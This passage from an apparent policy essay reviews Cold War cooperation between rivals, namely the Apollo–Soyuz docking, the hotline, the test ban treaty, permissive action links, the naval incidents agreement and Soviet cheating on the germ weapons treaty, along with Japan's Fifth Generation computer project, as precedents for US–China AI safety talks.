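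Kennedy's death mattered more if Sergei was right. It removed the American leader Khrushchev had come to know. It also made Apollo a memorial that Congress was reluctant to cut, which weakened the budget argument for sharing the work. Johnson repeated the offer of a joint mission, but Moscow did not accept.

On 3 August 1964 the Soviet government made its own moon landing a national priority, after its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, asked Khrushchev to approve one. The historians who edited Webb (1964), a NASA letter, conclude that this decision was why none of the American proposals went ahead. Khrushchev's fall from power that October came too late to be the cause.

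The date also means that the United States raced for more than three years against a country that had not approved a landing programme. Soviet engineers were building a large rocket and studying lunar flights, but nobody had committed to a landing, partly because Soviet leaders doubted that the Americans were serious. One of Korolev's engineers thought that Korolev changed his priorities after an American Saturn rocket launched a model Apollo capsule in May 1964. If so, the American effort helped bring about the Soviet landing programme.

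The joint landing is a partial case of rivalry crowding out cooperation. President Kennedy made the offer, and rivalry, in the form of military secrecy, was a major reason it failed. But it is hard to say the project would have gone ahead without the rivalry, because neither country would then have been paying for a moon landing in the 1960s. The joint landing was also only loosely a safety measure. Kennedy's 1962 letter mentioned the risks to astronauts, but his main aims in 1963 were political.

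### Treaties signed while the race was on

The rivals had more success agreeing on rules than on a shared expedition. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It also forbids any country to claim the moon and reserves it for peaceful use. Countries must help astronauts in distress and report dangers in space that could threaten astronauts. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the space race with helping to bring about the treaty. That is plausible, because each government had reason to settle the rules before the other reached the moon.

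The treaty was also easy to accept because it did not restrict the missiles that both countries relied on, which pass through space without staying there. Later in 1967 the United States disclosed that the Soviet Union was testing a weapon designed to travel partway around the earth in orbit. American officials decided that the weapon did not break the treaty, because it came down before completing a circuit and was tested without a nuclear warhead.

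A separate agreement of April 1968 made the duty to help astronauts more specific. A government that learns of a crew in trouble must notify the United Nations and the country that launched the crew. If the crew lands on its territory, it must rescue them and send them home promptly. NASA's 1964 list of possible projects had included the United States and the Soviet Union returning each other's capsules. By 1968 the danger was plain to both sides, because a launch pad fire had killed three American astronauts in January 1967 and a crash landing had killed a Soviet cosmonaut three months later.

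Neither treaty required anyone to reveal a rocket design or share the credit for a landing. But the treaties could not help a crew stranded in orbit, because American and Soviet ships could not dock with each other.

### The Apollo–Soyuz docking

In early docking systems, a probe on one craft fitted into a cone on the other, so two ships with the same part could not join. For rescue, engineers wanted a system that would let any ship dock with any other. They called it androgynous because both craft would carry the same basic mechanism and either could take the active role.

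In Moscow in late 1971, American and Soviet engineers settled on a docking design that gave each craft a movable ring with three solid guides projecting from it. The active ship extended its ring towards the other. The guides meshed and aligned the rings, and latches caught. Shock absorbers took up the impact, then an electric winch pulled the ring back until heavier hooks locked the ships together around an airtight seal.

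The two teams had started with different ideas about what was likely to fail. The Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers, and a leak could make one collapse, so they wanted many of them and proposed four guides and eight absorbers. The Soviet absorbers were electromechanical and more likely to jam in pairs, so their designer, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, wanted fewer and proposed three guides. According to Apollo Explorer, the engineers started from the Soviet layout because the Soviets had already invested in hardware and NASA had not. They let each country build its own shock absorbers. The latches that made the first catch followed the American design, and the heavier hooks followed a Soviet one that had already flown.

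This arrangement limited what each side had to reveal. The engineers had to agree on the shape of the guides, the position of the latches and the forces at contact, but they didn't need to know how the other side's shock absorbers worked inside. They also had to exchange information about radio tracking and cabin air. Apollo used nearly pure oxygen at low pressure and Soyuz used ordinary air, so the crews moved between the ships through an airlock. The arrangement did not cover the rockets, apart from practical limits such as the width of the Soviet launch cover, which kept the docking gear under 1.3 metres across.

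Even so, disclosure was slow. Caldwell Johnson, the American designer, complained in December 1971 that the two sides had made limited progress in exchanging drawings and performance data. He wanted frequent meetings between designers who could make decisions on the spot. According to NASA, the Americans accepted a Soviet request in April 1972 to dock with a Soyuz instead of a Salyut space station, which made the mission simpler. American critics later called the flight a technology giveaway, although much of NASA's engineering was already in print.

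The critics' worry had some basis, as the example of space suits shows. Three cosmonauts had died during re-entry in June 1971 without pressure suits, which might have saved them. Soviet specialists then took great interest in the American moon suits and asked to buy several. A CIA bulletin, summarised in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space* (2021), noted that a suit of the American type would also be essential for a Soviet moon landing. The same suit could therefore protect a crew and help a rival catch up. A docking ring was easier to share, because it was useful only if both sides had one.

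Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975. Two days later they separated and docked again, this time with the Soviet mechanism in the active role. The test proved that the system worked with either side active, but it did not create a rescue service. No Apollo flew again, and the United States had no crewed spacecraft until 1981. A later version of the Soviet mechanism joined the American space shuttle to Russia's Mir station in 1995.

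### Did détente produce the cooperation?

The joint flight became a symbol of détente, the easing of American–Soviet relations in the early 1970s, but the talks began earlier. Thomas Paine, NASA's new administrator, renewed his predecessors' proposals two months before the first moon landing in July 1969. His letters to the president of the Soviet Academy led to technical talks in the autumn of 1970. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement for the flight in Moscow in May 1972.

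Nixon had already decided to pursue space cooperation through both diplomats and technical agencies, but to delay a formal approach to Kosygin until a concrete proposal was likely to succeed. In April 1972 NASA's George Low told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that a joint flight in 1975 was realistic. The leaders were able and willing to sign an agreement because the engineers had done the technical work and relations had improved. The end of the moon race probably helped too, because the Americans had won and no longer risked losing first place by sharing a mission.

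There is less evidence that the flight in turn improved relations. Plans for a second mission were already moving slowly in 1974, and the mission never took place. Space cooperation shrank after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the United States let the main space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. The National Security Archive is therefore too generous in describing space cooperation as seemingly untouched by the worsening relations of the late 1970s and 1980s.

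Some practical work continued. In 1982 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite of a system, built with the United States, Canada and France, that finds ships and aircraft by their distress beacons. Within months it helped rescuers reach survivors of a Canadian plane crash. The 1962 agreement had also outlasted a crisis much worse than the one over Poland. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, argues that theories built on great-power rivalry lead scholars to expect little cooperation in this period and to overlook the cooperation that took place. The record supports this argument for weather data and distress beacons, which governments could continue without much publicity, but a televised handshake in orbit needed leaders who wanted to be seen together.

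### Prestige as a motive

The Americans chose the moon for prestige rather than military security. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA and Pentagon officials drafted a report in May 1961 that recommended a human landing to recover lost prestige, even if it had little military or scientific value. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a 2022 study by Barnhart that also stresses prestige in the space race and suggests parallels with US–China rivalry over AI.

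Prestige can make cooperation harder because only one country can be first. In the game described earlier, it raises the payoff from winning alone, even when the technology gives the winner no power over the loser. It could also discourage countries from sharing safety information. Both countries would have needed data about the lunar surface to land a crew safely, but NASA warned in its 1964 report that if the two programmes were running close together, this data might become critical to the race and either side might withhold it.

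But a leader can also gain prestige by making a generous offer. The historian Giles Alston argues that Kennedy valued the space programme mainly as a tool of foreign policy, which would explain why he was ready to trade the moon landing for better relations. A race for prestige can also end. Once Americans had walked on the moon, there was no first place left to protect, whereas a military advantage would have lasted.

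Secrecy explains many of the same events as prestige, since sharing weather data neither revealed rocket technology nor sacrificed prestige. Apollo–Soyuz is the clearest case for separating the two motives. Soviet rockets were still military secrets in 1975, but the engineers worked around the secrecy. They could not have done this in 1963, when nobody had yet docked two spacecraft, so the comparison does not prove that prestige was the larger obstacle to a joint landing.

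### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress again restricted space cooperation, this time with China. The Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, bars NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it. Wolf cited concerns about espionage and human rights. Later versions allow an exception if NASA certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and does not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment does not bar NASA from multilateral projects that include China.

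The amendment is much broader than the 1963 clause, which covered one kind of mission for one year, but it has not prevented all safety cooperation. In 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. In 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had contacted NASA for the first time to warn of a possible collision between satellites, and had offered to move its own. These are narrow exchanges about an immediate danger, more like the distress beacons than a joint mission. There is no sign of a refused Chinese offer comparable to Kennedy's, so the amendment's existence does not show how much cooperation it has prevented.

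Because the restriction sits in annual spending laws, Congress must renew it each year. The bill that could renew it for 2027 is the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), which the committee reported on 15 May 2026. The Senate had not yet acted later that month, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). Politics in the House did not favour closer ties. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, agreed that the United States needed to stay ahead of China in space (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote*, 2026).

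## Safety measures shared between nuclear rivals, and a treaty that was broken

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and each leader had to guess what the other was doing in the meantime. Within ten months the two governments agreed on a direct line between their capitals and a treaty limiting nuclear tests, even though the United States was still deploying the missiles it had ordered during the missile gap scare.

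### The hotline

The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed the line in April 1962 and Moscow submitted a draft in June, but the talks stalled until the missile crisis showed both sides why they needed it. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963.

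According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first hotline linked teleprinters, not telephones, in the Pentagon and the Kremlin. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. The negotiators preferred writing to speech because a call would have depended on rapid interpretation, and a leader might have said something rash. The two sides encrypted messages with a commercial Norwegian machine and exchanged tapes of random keys, so neither had to reveal its own secret ciphers.

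Operators tested the line every day from 30 August 1963. Sources disagree about when it first carried a real message. The Arms Control Association says the United States used it when Kennedy was assassinated that November, but the Office of the Historian says the first substantive message came from Kosygin, the Soviet premier, on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages before the war ended on 10 June.

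The exchange on 8 June came closest to what the hotline's designers intended. Israeli forces had attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

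Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take any necessary action, "including military", if Israeli troops did not stop advancing in Syria. The Americans made no threat in return and reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting stopped that day.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because leaders could answer each other before their diplomats and spies had reported. On 10 June the KGB told one of its officers to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but he had lunch with an American official too late to matter. The hotline also did not make either side more willing to communicate, and the leaders had not used it during the three weeks before the war, when they might have prevented the fighting.

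Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which the superpowers used the hotline between their leaders during the Cold War. In 1987 the superpowers added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where officials exchange the notices that arms agreements require. These centres are a closer precedent for the AI incident channel discussed in US–China talks in 2026 than the hotline is, because officials use them routinely, not only in emergencies.

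### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Open-air nuclear tests harmed people far from the test site. In March 1954 an American bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, exploded with about 15 megatons, though its designers had expected eight. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. Talks on a ban began in 1955, and the main obstacle for the next eight years was how to check compliance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

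Underground tests caused most of the trouble in monitoring a nuclear test ban, because a small buried explosion and a small earthquake produce similar tremors. In 1958, experts from both blocs designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, and agreed that inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. New data from American tests then showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes were less reliable than they had thought. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven.

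Trust had suffered in the meantime. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, without a treaty. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it did not test. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. This broke no treaty, and the Soviet Union had warned that French tests might lead it to resume. But a test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets were probably planning theirs while diplomats were still negotiating.

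The solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban. Moscow rejected that proposal in 1962, but Khrushchev took it up in July 1963. The negotiators then finished a treaty in ten days, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Aircraft can collect debris from an open-air explosion beyond the tester's borders, and both sides thought they could police such a ban with their existing equipment. The treaty has no international verification and leaves each party to rely on its own technical means, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

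The National Security Archive calls the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty a significant public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because it made underground tests routine and the superpowers used them to develop new weapons.

The comprehensive ban that the two sides failed to reach is a better candidate for crowding out than the joint moon landing, because both governments had made detailed offers and differed by only four inspections a year. Rivalry contributed to the failure, since Soviet leaders saw inspectors as potential spies. But a compromise of five inspections would not have settled the matter, because the two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and what evidence would justify a visit. The technical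 doubt about small explosions was also real, and would have troubled any government that took the ban seriously.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Later electronic versions take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers bury these locks deep inside the warhead because a thief could wire around one on the outside.

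American officials first wanted the locks because they were worried about their own allies. By about 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and visiting inspectors found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with them while a single young American sentry stood guard. Records published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". On 6 June 1962, four months before the missile crisis, Kennedy used the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to order the locks for all American weapons assigned to NATO commands.

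An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been at least as dangerous to Americans as an unauthorised American one, so it was in their interest for Soviet weapons to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly for the benefit of Soviet listeners. The United States disclosed the locks' existence, purpose and general principle, but withheld the circuits, the codes and the methods for defeating tampering. Very little about those details is public even now.

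This division worked because the idea was the most useful part. Soviet engineers could build their own lock once their leaders wanted one, and a lock designed for an American warhead would not have fitted a Soviet warhead. It is hard to tell how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to deny local commanders control of nuclear weapons.

The United States was slow to protect its own weapons, and its military resisted the locks for years. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller American weapons abroad still had none. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Rivalry with Moscow does not explain any of this delay, which shows that safety measures can also fail for ordinary bureaucratic reasons.

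### Ding's study of sharing between rivals

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why states share nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and withhold it from others. His cases include American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, and Russia after 1991. According to Hatz's summary, Ding's answer is that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

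A government can share a simple safeguard by describing it, as McNaughton did, but a complex one requires long conversations between engineers, because much of what they know is not in any drawing. Those conversations are risky for both sides. Engineers who give help may reveal how their weapons work or how someone could defeat the lock, and those who receive it may have to describe the warhead that the lock must fit. Ding argues that such transfers therefore require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, not just political will at the top.

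Events in the 1990s fit this account. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together to secure nuclear material. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads.

American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but these did not last as long. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and safety that was eager to learn. The exchanges stopped around 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States never gave China its PAL technology.

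Ding's explanation is plausible, but a handful of cases cannot distinguish it from simpler ones. In 1994, Russia was poor and wanted American money, and few Americans still saw it as a rival racing to overtake them. In 1999, Americans suspected China of espionage. Trust among scientists rose and fell along with relations between the governments, so either could have produced the results.

The recipient's distrust can also hinder sharing. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had considered giving PALs to Pakistan, a partner rather than a rival, after the September 2001 attacks. American lawyers objected, and Pakistani officials feared that the devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

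Later US cooperation with China has also broken down. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met there for unofficial talks in July 2026. This looks more like a case of crowding out than the refusal to share PALs does, because the cooperation was already under way and addressed a danger both countries recognised. NTI helps to run the unofficial talks and wants official ones to resume, so its explanation needs support from records of why officials stopped meeting.

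### The Incidents at Sea agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes steered at each other to see which would turn away first. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks on preventing such incidents in April 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day after Nixon and Kosygin approved the Apollo–Soyuz flight.

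The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and to use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at the bridge. Each navy had to warn of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships but dropped the demand.

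Accounts of the agreement usually cite more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s. Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1985 article in *International Security*, found that serious incidents became much less common after 1972, and he called the agreement a quiet success. The counts are hard to compare exactly because they depend on what captains chose to report, and the annual meetings gave captains a new reason to report incidents. Détente could explain some of the early improvement, but not why the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the two governments were cutting other contacts.

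The rules worked against accidents and reckless seamanship, but they could not stop a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet Union rejected the American claim to a right of passage through its coastal waters.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before it signed the naval agreement, and then violated the convention for nearly two decades. The convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, because his advisers thought that germ weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones.

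Soviet leaders expanded their own programme instead. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Fear of a Western lead helped Soviet biologists get funding, much as alarm over Sputnik had helped American schools get it.

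In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It did make them, which gave it good cover for other work, including developing antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. The Defence Ministry kept its own laboratories and gave Biopreparat much of its direction.

The best-known figures for the programme's size come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he put the whole programme's workforce at about 60,000, with roughly half in Biopreparat. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. The plant was to begin full production only if war seemed near, so this figure describes capacity rather than a stockpile, a distinction Americans had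 lost sight of in the missile gap. Other specialists dispute some of Alibek's claims, but not that the programme was by far the largest of its kind.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, that was run by the Defence Ministry rather than Biopreparat. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980 and did not accept the explanation, but could not disprove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, found the Soviet account plausible for years.

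Meselson changed his mind after he took a team to the city in 1992. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

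The convention had no way to detect any of this. It provided for no inspectors and did not require countries to declare their laboratories. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A British draft from 1969 would have let the UN investigate alleged *use* of germ weapons, but that would not have exposed a secret factory.

Inspectors would also have had a harder job than those who checked for nuclear tests. The same fermentation tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and satellite photographs of a building don't show what is in its tanks. Unless there is an accident, a germ factory doesn't spread evidence across borders as an atmospheric bomb test does. Even after the accident at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, outsiders argued for 13 years about what had happened.

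Insiders exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him while he was ending the Cold War. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where staff had hidden or removed evidence and refused some requests. What the experts saw strengthened their suspicions, but they had known where to look because of Pasechnik.

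Alibek joined the return visit to American sites that December. Soviet officials had told him for years that the United States was cheating too, but he found idle or converted buildings. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the main Russian military laboratories never opened to Western inspectors.

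The breach harmed the United States less than it might have, because the country had given up germ weapons it did not think it needed and had kept its nuclear forces. In the game described earlier, its payoff for cooperating alone was well above the worst case. A country that gave up a technology it thought decisive, and then learned that its rival had not, would be in a much worse position.

### What each side of the AI debate takes from these cases

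Supporters of safety talks with China point out that Washington and Moscow cooperated when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of permissive action links (PALs) that a country may want to keep its competitors safer for its own safety. It also warns that help that makes Chinese AI safer might make it more capable. RAND therefore suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting. Such talks would be closer to the hotline and the naval agreement than to the later work on warheads.

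Sceptics cite Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Hatz credits one critic with the objection that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because it is digital and hard to detect. A data centre also looks the same from the air whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. On this view, an agreement to limit AI would restrict the country that kept it and help the one that cheated.

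Supporters can answer that the germ weapons treaty had no inspections, so its failure is a reason to include them. This is only partly convincing, because the 1991 visits showed how much a determined host can hide even from experts inside the building. AI inspections would have to be more effective, perhaps by tracking specialised chips, which are easier to count than bacteria.

The sceptics' argument is strong against a limit that nobody can check, but much weaker against measures that are useful even if the rival is cheating elsewhere. While Biopreparat was growing, Soviet captains were following the rules at sea and Soviet engineers were building a docking ring with NASA. The naval agreement made American sailors safer regardless of what Biopreparat was doing at Stepnogorsk.

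## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and how it came to be seen as a threat

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which planned and funded much of the country's industrial research, announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project at an international conference in Tokyo. The project was a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason. Unlike the Soviet germ programme, it had a published plan, and foreigners could visit its laboratory and see how many people worked there. Some American experts still described it as a bid to dominate the world's computer industry.

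### The plan

The name came from a common way of dividing computer history into generations. The first used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits, and the fourth chips with far more circuits on each. In the mid-1970s MITI asked a Japanese computing research body to study what should come next. A committee took up the work in 1979 and held more than a hundred meetings before settling on a design, according to Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre, whose account appears in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

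The committee proposed a prototype in which about 1,000 processors would together perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. Researchers would spend three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on the complete machine.

Japanese planners wanted more than faster computers. They expected the new machines to hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions, according to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from the book that did most to alarm Americans. The planners also hoped to raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, and to help with the problems of an ageing population.

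### Logic programming

The Japanese planners based the project on logic programming, a method in which the programmer states facts and rules and leaves the computer to work out what follows from them. They began with Prolog, a language that researchers in France and Britain had developed. A complete Prolog program can be three lines long:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
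```

The first two lines state the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yui. The third states the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. The program contains no instructions for finding anyone's grandchildren. If a user asks who Hana's grandchildren are, the computer puts Hana in place of X and looks for a fact that lists her as a parent. It finds Ken in the first line, then looks for his children and finds Yui in the second. Applying the rule and matching the two facts takes about three logical inferences, the unit the project used to measure speed.

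Logic programming seemed well suited to a machine with many processors. If Hana had ten children, ten processors could each check one child's family at the same time. But standard Prolog tries the possibilities one at a time and goes back when one fails. Furukawa called its lack of concurrency a serious problem.

Kazunori Ueda, one of the project's researchers, designed a replacement for Prolog in which each rule begins with a test. Once a rule passes its test, the computer commits to it and drops the alternatives. That made it easier to run many parts of a program at once, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search through every possible answer. Ueda's design became the core of KL1, the language of the project's parallel machines. Researchers elsewhere did most of the work on running Prolog itself in parallel, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022).

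### What the project built and what it cost

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to run the project. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, recruited about 40 people under 35, mostly on three-year loans from their employers. Two years later there were 42, of whom 35 came from eight electronics companies, four from the national telephone company and three from MITI (Ahl, 1984, *Progress on the project*, an interview with Fuchi). By 1992 the institute had about 200 researchers, including some foreign visitors (Michard, 1992).

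The government spent about ¥8 billion on the first stage, ¥22 billion on the second and nearly ¥25 billion on the last, which took four years instead of three. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million.

That looks close to the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck said the Japanese government had announced in 1981, but the yen had since risen sharply against the dollar. At the exchange rate Ahl used in 1984, the same yen would have been worth about $230 million. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also expected industry to match the government's money and perhaps double it. The companies lent staff, but MITI paid the whole budget, which was only about $2 million in the first year.

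The table compares the announced goals with the results. The speed comes from *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), and the processor count comes from ICOT.

| Announced goal | Result |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 150 million |
| Finished in ten years | Eleven years, plus two to adapt the software for ordinary computers |
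| Computers that converse, learn, and understand speech and pictures | Demonstration programs for narrower tasks, such as legal reasoning and proving theorems |
| Higher productivity across the economy | Almost no practical use by 1992 |

The engineering was impressive. On a machine with 256 processors, one theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast as on a single processor, 86 per cent of the maximum possible speedup. ICOT's researchers also wrote a complete operating system for the parallel machines in a programming language they had designed.

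### Why hardly anyone used it

Feigenbaum and Shrobe judged that the Japanese computer makers lost interest because the project produced no stream of useful applications and relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. The software also ran well only on ICOT's special hardware, which few people had. Several foreign scientists who reviewed the project in 1992 thought the hardware mattered less in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake.

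Ordinary computers were improving quickly during the project. Building a special machine for logical inference seemed sensible in 1982, but ten years later a buyer could get a fast general-purpose computer that ran existing software. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum blamed the same rapid gains in conventional chips for the failure of several American makers of parallel computers.

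The computer makers may never have been fully committed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck found that some had supplied researchers only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to become an international embarrassment. Fuchi told Ahl in 1984 that attitudes had changed dramatically. But in 1992 Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar European laboratory, wondered whether ICOT had done enough to win the manufacturers' real support (Gallaire, *Report on FGCS Project*).

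These explanations account for the project's lack of sales better than its failure to produce an intelligent computer. The project might have had more users if it had used standard chips and a popular programming language, but it still would not have produced a computer that could hold a conversation and learn from it, because nobody in any country knew how to build one in 1992.

### How the project became a threat

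Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. His research group produced one of the best known, which diagnosed blood infections. He saw the Japanese plan early, and in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments warning of the danger from Japan, according to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*.

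In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, therefore planned to dominate the knowledge industry and become the leading industrial power. They warned that without a large effort of its own, the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

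The warning about Japan, like the missile gap, was a forecast. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, put the American lead at two to three years and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". The book also described a visit in August 1982 to ICOT, the project's research institute, which had forty researchers at long tables, two Apple II computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals. It acknowledged that this did not look like the site of a revolution. Its case rested on Japan's intentions and national character, much as the Air Force's high missile estimates had rested on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

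*The great race*, a Christian Science Monitor review from August 1983, lists the responses the book considered for the United States: doing nothing, forming industrial consortia, concentrating on software, setting up a national laboratory, or starting a joint venture with the Japanese. The book strongly favored the national laboratory. The reviewer accepted the book's picture of a race and asked only whether Japan could build the machines first.

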